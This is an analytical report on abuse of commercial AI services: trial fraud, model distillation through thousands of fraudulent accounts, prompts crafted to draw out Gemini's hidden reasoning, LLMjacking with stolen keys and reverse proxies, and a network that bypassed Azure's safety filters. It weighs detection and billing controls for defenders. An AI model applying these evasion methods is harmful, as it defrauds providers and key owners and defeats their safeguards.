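Lin and Wang say Radar predicts trial abuse with 90% accuracy, but they don't define accuracy. If one sign-up in six is abusive, a firm that accepted everyone would be right about 83% of them. At that rate of abuse, if Radar is right about 90% of both abusers and honest customers, then out of 600 sign-ups it would block 90 of the 100 abusers and 50 of the 500 honest customers, so more than a third of the people it blocked would be honest. The figure could also mean that 90% of the people Radar blocks are abusers. That would be much better, but 55,000 of the 550,000 trials that Stripe says it blocked at four AI firms in two months would still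 have been from honest customers. Lin and Wang also count missed cancellations as abuse, which could include people who merely forgot to cancel.

Stripe estimates that blocking those 550,000 trials saved the four firms $4.4 million, or $8 per trial. Wrongly blocking a customer who would have paid $20 a month for a year loses $240 in revenue, as much as blocking 30 trials saves. A firm with high prices and cheap trials should therefore set a lenient threshold. Stripe's guide *Free trial abuse* also recommends rate limits, monitoring during the trial, and "progressive friction", meaning extra checks for riskier sign-ups. An honest customer with a suspicious email address might then have to confirm a phone number instead of losing the trial.

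Stripe has an obvious interest in making trial abuse look serious, and its growth figures are inconsistent. Sands told Roberts that abuse had more than doubled in six months, but told Every that it had quadrupled in the same length of time. Lin and Wang report 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. The periods and definitions may differ. Lin and Wang also count only the abuse that Stripe's models detected, so their figure would rise if the models improved or if more AI firms joined Stripe.

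Independent figures are scarce. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, says that roughly a quarter of authentication attempts at its most heavily targeted AI customers are blocked. This is broadly in line with Stripe's one in six, but WorkOS, like Stripe, sells protection, and its figure covers only the customers with the worst problem. Hou and colleagues found account rotation in freeloading projects, which confirms that people automate the use of many accounts but does not show how many sign-ups are false.

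### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a larger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid outsiders to do so without permission. Those who copy a model anyway want its behaviour, such as the way it reasons or writes code. Free computing is at most a bonus, and a copier might pay full price for every token. But copying a large model takes so many requests that copiers spread them over networks of accounts, and the provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

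Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which one person could reach in a few months of ordinary use.

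Many of the individual requests also looked ordinary. One example from Anthropic told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data, an instruction a business could well write. The copiers were detectable because they sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of accounts that all concentrated on the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns, apparently to spread the load. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some unrelated customers might also try a new model on its first day, but so many would be unlikely to switch at the same time.

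Google had described a smaller case 11 days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, but not how many accounts sent them. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts covered a wide range of tasks and told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language, in an attempt to bring out the full text. Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The odd instruction, combined with the range of tasks, gave this campaign away, whereas Anthropic's copiers had concentrated on a few abilities. A detector that looks only for narrow, repetitive topics could miss a campaign like this one.

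The three companies that Anthropic accused had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with them and has published only part of its evidence. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the same accusation and also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

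### What happened after the bans

Anthropic responded in February by adding classifiers and tools for finding coordinated accounts, tightening checks on some kinds of account, and sharing technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It had already noticed that the services reselling access to Claude replaced each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

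These measures didn't end the copying. Anthropic's September update, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for three companies. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. If each account had cost $10 to set up, replacing the first pool would have cost about $50,000, a small sum for a company training a leading model. The thief with a $25 trial gives up once an account costs more than its tokens are worth, but that limit doesn't apply to a copier.

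The update also contains enough figures to estimate how busy each account was. The last column below gives these estimates, assuming that the companies divided the traffic evenly and used every account throughout.

| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
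| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit on each account might have slowed Alibaba, although 860 requests a day is only one every 100 seconds, which a business could easily send. No usable limit would have affected the other two. Moonshot's requests were especially hard to recognise by content because real people had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own model, Kimi, while Moonshot secretly passed their questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training.

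Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. This should be more effective than banning accounts one at a time, because the attacker loses the whole pool at once and has to interrupt the work. It doesn't affect any pool that the provider hasn't yet connected to the others.

### How providers link accounts

Account linking means inferring from shared traces that one party runs several accounts. Honest people share most of these traces too.

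| Shared trace | What it may indicate | Honest people who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person pays for many accounts | Staff with a company card |
| Network address | All the traffic comes from one place | Offices, universities, households |
| Device fingerprint | One machine opens many accounts | People at a library computer |
| Timing | One program controls the accounts | Colleagues on the same shift |
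| Wording of requests | The accounts use one template | Users of the same popular tool |

Chance matches can produce many false links on a large service, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A service with n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts matched by accident only once in a million comparisons, the provider would still find about 500,000 false links. Chains of links can also group unrelated accounts. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a network address with a third, a system that follows every link puts all three in one group, even though the first and third have nothing in common.

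Requiring several traces to match reduces false links between accounts, provided that the traces are independent. If two independent traces each match by chance in one pair of accounts out of a thousand, both will match in only one pair out of a million. But colleagues in one office may share a payment card, a network address, working hours and standard prompts. By these measures, a firm that gives 200 employees separate accounts resembles a network of 200 false ones, and further matches of the same kind make the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

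Attackers who know this avoid leaving the same traces on several accounts. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary household connections. A provider that blocks a proxy's IP address may also block the household. Refusing virtual cards would turn away legitimate payments too. Sands says these cards make up about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies on Stripe. The wording of requests is harder to disguise if the attacker needs it to get a particular kind of answer. Alibaba put the same instruction in each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and a provider can match that text even across accounts that have no card or address in common.

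Linking also reduces privacy. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude to train their models* reports an X user's objection that Anthropic was in effect announcing how easily it can identify its users. Anthropic had a good reason to identify these users, but similar methods could presumably identify a journalist or dissident who signs up under another name. An investigation can also expose bystanders. The September update describes material that Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers submitted, including surveillance data on one person and working passwords for a Russian government database. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded this material, apparently without telling the customers, and Anthropic then examined it.

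Identity checks make accounts harder for fraudsters to get and keep. Anthropic can now require proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't provide it. Checking only suspects spares most customers the trouble, but a customer wrongly suspected has to hand over personal documents or lose the account. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploit most, so honest students and small firms have to meet the same requirements. The checks are not foolproof, since resellers already open accounts with false identities and stolen cards.

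### When heavy use is honest

The US agencies advise companies to watch for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately, and single subscriptions with the traffic of a whole business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these signs along with coordinated behaviour across accounts and sudden changes in identifying details.

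The signs based on volume have innocent explanations. A company may have a program translate customer emails through the night. Someone may subscribe for an urgent project and reach the limit on the first day. A customer who pays a flat fee and uses the whole allowance is only taking what the provider sold. If that makes the subscription unprofitable, the provider can change the price or the limit.

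Repetition is just as common among honest customers. A business that builds a product on a language model sends the same system prompt with every request, and a researcher testing a model may send thousands of questions in one format. Repetition across accounts with no apparent connection is more suspicious, but thousands of unrelated people use the same coding tools, and each tool may attach its own standard text to their requests. The provider has to recognise and discount that text before treating matching wording as evidence. A similar problem arose with Khilar's monitor when a company tested a model from several accounts.

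Mistakes matter more if the provider acts in secret. Help Net Security reports the agencies' advice that companies can vary their answers to suspected copiers, limit the depth of reasoning, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. A copier who doesn't notice won't switch to new accounts, as they might after a ban, and may train on poor data. But an honest customer under suspicion would be paying for one model and getting another. Unlike someone who loses an account, this customer might not know to complain, and might blame their own software or rely on a worse answer.

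The agencies say that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model. This protects evaluators the provider already knows, but an evaluator who tests the public service from an ordinary account could still measure the weaker model without knowing it. A provider could instead slow a suspicious account and ask its owner to explain the traffic. An honest business could usually answer, but a copier would take the question as a warning to move on.

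## Stolen keys and million-dollar bills

Running thousands of fake accounts takes work, and the provider can close them at any time. A thief with a stolen key uses the account of a real customer, who has a payment method on file and often a high usage limit. The security firm Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for this practice in 2024. It has led to the largest documented bills for stolen model use, up to $1 million at one company.

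The thief doesn't need to reprogram the model, which writes code or essays as it would for any customer, but the wrong customer gets the bill. Methods that examine queries therefore have little evidence of misuse to find. In May 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike investigated a thief who seemed to be forwarding requests from their own customers. According to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, the requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions. A detector that looks for nearly identical requests would probably have missed them.

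### From an estimate to real bills

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the first case Sysdig found. Intruders stole cloud credentials from a computer running vulnerable software and tried to use them to access Anthropic's Claude 2 through Amazon's cloud. They had a program that could check credentials for ten AI services without running any real queries. For Amazon's service, it sent a request that was bound to fail, and the type of error showed whether the account had access.

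The best-known figure from that report, $46,000 a day, is a worst-case calculation and not a recorded loss. Amazon's initial quota for Claude 2 allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, and Brucato took the average of the input and output prices, $0.016 per thousand tokens. A thief who used the full quota in four regions around the clock would run up

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Later in 2024, Sysdig estimated that the cost could exceed $100,000 a day for newer, more expensive models such as Claude 3 Opus, CyberInsider reported. Sysdig had also found thieves switching on models that their victims had not enabled.

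Two years later, victims were receiving bills of this size. On 2 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published a report on cases Mandiant had handled that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report as describing charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. These losses are probably much larger than those in a typical theft, since a company that loses a few hundred dollars is unlikely to call in Mandiant.

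Jamie Collier of GTIG told reporters in Warsaw that the group had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Polish account of the briefing, notes that none of the incidents in the report were in Europe but that the method would work anywhere.

### The resale trade

Some people use stolen access themselves, and others sell it. A seller usually runs a reverse proxy, a program that receives customers' requests and forwards each one using a stolen key, so the customers never see the keys. Brucato found traces of such a program in the 2024 attack. By early 2025, online communities had formed around these proxies. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes people using the proxies to make sexual images, write school essays and get round national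 bans on ChatGPT.

The trade has since become more commercial. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes silver.inc, a service that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price and accepted PayPal. The researchers who uncovered it had set up decoy AI servers, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. That figure indicates how actively people were searching for open servers, but doesn't measure how much computing they stole.

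GTIG calls services that pool and resell stolen access "LLM Mixers". It found that one group may break into companies while another runs the mixer. It also reported in September that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled during 2026. Infor.pl takes the increase as a sign of rising demand, though prices would also rise if accounts became harder to steal.

One mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. GTIG believes Jet Night can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, since a reseller could also use free trials, but GTIG found someone supplying the service with stolen keys. Help Net Security adds that Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

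### Half a million calls in eight hours

The person supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. If all the costs came from those calls, the rates were roughly

500,000 calls / 28,800 seconds = 17 calls a second

$1,000,000 / 500,000 calls = $2 a call

$1,000,000 / 8 hours = $125,000 an hour

At $10 per million tokens, a $2 call would use 200,000 tokens, about as many as a long novel. A coding agent that resends much of a program with each request can use that many. A $60 monthly subscription would pay for only 30 such calls. Jet Night would have needed a month's fees from almost 17,000 subscribers to cover the bill, so the victim may have lost far more than the thieves gained.

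However, the million may have built up over more than eight hours. Infor.pl gives the calls and the costs in separate sentences, so the eight hours may cover only the calls. Google's summary also cites "$100,000 in a single day", which would be an oddly low figure if one victim had lost nearly ten times as much in eight hours.

The speed makes a large difference to which alerts could have helped. A budget alert sends a message when spending passes a threshold, while a hard cap stops the service. Both depend on how quickly the provider turns use into billing data. If B is the money left in the budget, r the thief's spending per hour, d the delay in the billing data and h the time someone takes to respond, the charges before the theft stops are about

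B + r(d + h)

Suppose the victim normally spends $30,000 a month on AI and has $15,000 of this month's budget left. At $125,000 an hour, the thief uses that up in about seven minutes. The table shows the charges under different hypothetical delays.

| Control | Billing delay | Response time | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | None | None | $15,000 |
| Budget alert | None | 1 hour | $140,000 |
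| Hard cap | 4 hours | None | $515,000 |
| Budget alert | 4 hours | 1 hour | $640,000 |
| Budget alert | 8 hours | 1 hour | $1 million |

A cap based on billing data four hours old would still have allowed half the loss. With an eight-hour delay, the alert would have arrived after the calls had ended.

If the million instead built up evenly over ten days, the thief was spending about $4,200 an hour. An alert with a four-hour delay and a one-hour response would then have limited the charges to about $36,000. In that case the victim probably had no alert, or nobody acted on it. Allan Juma of the security firm ESET says in ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* that cloud platforms warn about unusual spending only if the customer has set up alerts. Juma also cites Google's advice that security staff, as well as the finance department, should see the billing data.

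Finance departments may struggle to notice the theft in time. PYMNTS's *The CFO's Guide to LLMjacking* observes that ordinary invoice controls were not designed for charges that build up at machine speed. The invoice also comes from a real supplier for computing it did provide, so checks for fake suppliers would not catch the theft.

Counting calls reveals the theft sooner than waiting for prices. If the victim normally makes 10,000 calls a day, or seven a minute, the thief's 1,000 a minute would stand out almost immediately. After one minute, when an alarm could sound, the charges would be about $2,000. But if someone then took an hour to respond, the bill would reach about $127,000, so such an early alarm is useful mainly if it suspends the key automatically.

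A limit on tokens or calls per minute works without billing data. Brucato's estimate is capped at $46,080 because Amazon's quotas would have prevented the thief from using more. In the CrowdStrike case, the thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, almost 100 times the Jet Night rate, before throttling limited the rest.

Automatic limits can also harm the customer. A shop that hits its cap on a busy day loses its chatbot when it needs the chatbot most, and an attacker who wants to disrupt the shop could trigger the cap on purpose. Google recommends limits for each model and separate keys for each model and environment, so that a key from a simple internal tool doesn't give access to the most expensive models. With separate keys, suspending one also doesn't shut down everything else.

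### Signs that a key is in the wrong hands

A company can look for changes in how someone uses a key as well as in how much it costs. The clearest sign is an AI service that nobody at the company switched on. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders enabled a service that was off when they broke in. A company with a cloud account can therefore receive an AI bill even if it doesn't use AI. Any AI use on such an account is suspicious, so the company doesn't need a normal level of use for comparison. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports Google's advice to treat the unauthorised enabling of a service as a critical security event.

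A company that does use AI needs a baseline, a record of normal activity. MSSP Alert recommends one for both users and systems, since abnormal logins or a jump in consumption may be the only obvious signs of LLMjacking. A baseline for each key is more informative than one for the whole company. If a program uses its key to summarise invoices with a cheap model on weekday mornings, a call from that key to an expensive model on a Saturday night is worth investigating, even if it costs only a few cents.

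Changes like these also have innocent causes. Developers and thieves both try new models as soon as they come out. Sysdig found that thieves had access to DeepSeek's R1 model the day after its release.

Location checks have similar limitations. Juma suggests an immediate review if someone uses a South African company's account from China or Cambodia and the company has no staff there. But mixers can hide where requests come from, and a thief who forwards them through a server in the victim's country would pass this check. The check might also flag an employee travelling on business.

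Thieves often test a key before using it heavily. GTIG found a group that sent requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. The invalid requests Brucato described cost nothing, but they leave errors in the activity log, and Sysdig provides a rule to detect them. A bug in a legitimate developer's program can produce the same error, so a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft.

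The intruders in Brucato's case also checked whether the victim was recording prompts and answers. Amazon's standard activity log omits this text, so customers who want to record it have to turn on a separate log. The reverse proxy Brucato identified is designed to reject keys from Amazon accounts with that log turned on. Turning it on may deter some thieves, but the company then has to store whatever its own staff and customers type.

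A baseline for each key fails if the thief keeps making new keys. In one of Google's cases, the thief used a "burn and rotate" strategy, repeatedly creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. To catch this, a company has to monitor account and key creation, and set limits on the whole project as well as on each key.

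A leaked key is less useful to a thief if it expires quickly. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity-management company FusionAuth recommends short-lived keys over permanent ones, and recommends restricting each key to the models it is needed for. The lifetime would have to be very short. When researchers at Entro Labs deliberately exposed valid Amazon keys on public websites, attackers began probing them after 17 minutes on average, and in one case after nine (GBHackers, 2025).

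A key that expired an hour after it leaked would still leave an average thief 43 minutes, enough to run up about $90,000 in charges at the Jet Night rate. But it would be useless to someone who found it in old code a month later. Short-lived keys also offer little protection if a permanent one can create them. The thief in the CrowdStrike case used a long-term key to obtain temporary credentials with wider permissions.

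### Thefts too small to notice

The million-dollar cases are the easiest to detect. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief using two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, but one who doesn't automate heavy use might go unnoticed. At $10 per million tokens, two billion would cost $20,000 a day.

Resellers have an incentive to keep each theft small, because a victim who notices will revoke the key. Dark Reading explains that they spread their customers' requests over dozens or hundreds of keys. Sysdig found one proxy with 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. A reseller who took $50 a day from each of 55 victims would take $82,500 a month, but each victim would lose only $1,500.

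Suppose one of these victims spends an average of $1,000 a day on AI, and its daily spending has a standard deviation of $200. An extra $50 is well within the normal variation. Averaging over n days reduces the standard deviation to 200/√n, so for $50 to stand out by three standard deviations, the company needs

n = (3 × 200 / 50)² = 144 days

By then the thief has taken $7,200. The calculation also assumes that honest use stays level. If honest use grows by 10% a month, daily spending rises by another $50 in about two weeks, and nobody looking at the total could tell the theft from the growth.

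The same $50 a day is easier to spot when each key has its own baseline. If the stolen key normally costs $20 a day, its daily cost rises overnight to $70, three and a half times the usual amount. But a separate baseline helps very little if the stolen key is the main one behind a busy product, because $50 is small compared with its normal daily cost.

A company that runs a model on its own machines may receive no AI bill. Sysdig found an attack tool using a model on a server that anyone on the internet could reach without a key. Theft from such a server raises the owner's electricity bill and slows the service, and a budget alert for cloud spending would not reveal either effect.

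### Who pays

The provider initially bills the customer whose key was stolen, because it records the thief's calls as ordinary use. Collier describes Google's approach to cloud security as "shared fate", in which Google protects its data centres and customers look after their logins. Microsoft's customer agreement makes the customer responsible for any use of Microsoft's products that breaches the agreement. That clause is about people to whom the customer gives access, so a customer could argue that it doesn't cover a thief, but would still have to contest the bill.

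Google's figures are for charges, so customers' final losses would be smaller if a provider cancelled part of a bill. The provider would then bear the cost of running the model, which may be well below the listed price, and lose any sales it had to turn away because the thief was using the capacity. Where one company's cloud hosts another company's model, their contract would determine which of them absorbs the loss.

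Customers and providers could reasonably share the loss, because both can help prevent it. The customer is better able to keep a key out of public code, but the provider sees the calls as they arrive and can slow or stop them. Always refunding stolen use would give customers less reason to protect their keys, but never refunding it would give providers less reason to offer fast alerts and working caps.

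Besides running up a bill, heavy theft can use up the customer's quota and block its own staff and products. The stolen credentials may also give access to much more than a model. In one of Google's cases, the intruder searched the victim's databases for passwords and sensitive information.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The main legal response so far is a civil suit that Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen customer keys to enter the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and that they bypassed its safety filters and made thousands of harmful images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that the network's members collected exposed keys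 from public sources and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft divides the network into people who wrote the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them. One of the tools was the same kind of reverse proxy that Brucato had come across in 2024.

The suit relies partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Lawyers thought the law was unlikely to cover the use of Chipotle's public chatbot for coding, but it fits stolen keys much better. Azure requires customers to identify themselves, so someone who gets in with another customer's key bypasses a technical barrier, which even the narrow reading of the law covers.

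Three of the unnamed defendants apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, but Microsoft is suing them over how they gained access to the model. Its other claims include copyright and trademark violations, racketeering, and interference with its property and contracts.

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and the filings became public in January 2025. Microsoft says members then began blaming one another, some in emails to its lawyers, and that others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to American and foreign law enforcement.

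The case has had few known results beyond the seizures. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, says the seizures cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no arrests, judgment or damages in this case, although it reports arrests in Nigeria in one other case and prison sentences in Egypt in another. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no development except the seizure order. Even if Microsoft wins damages, it may struggle to collect them from defendants in Iran or Vietnam.

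Microsoft sees the group's reaction as evidence that legal action is a powerful deterrent. It may well have deterred these people, but it doesn't seem to have deterred others for long, since GTIG described a growing resale market less than two years after the seizure. The reverse proxy was open source, so a new seller could set up a similar service without help from the people Microsoft had sued.
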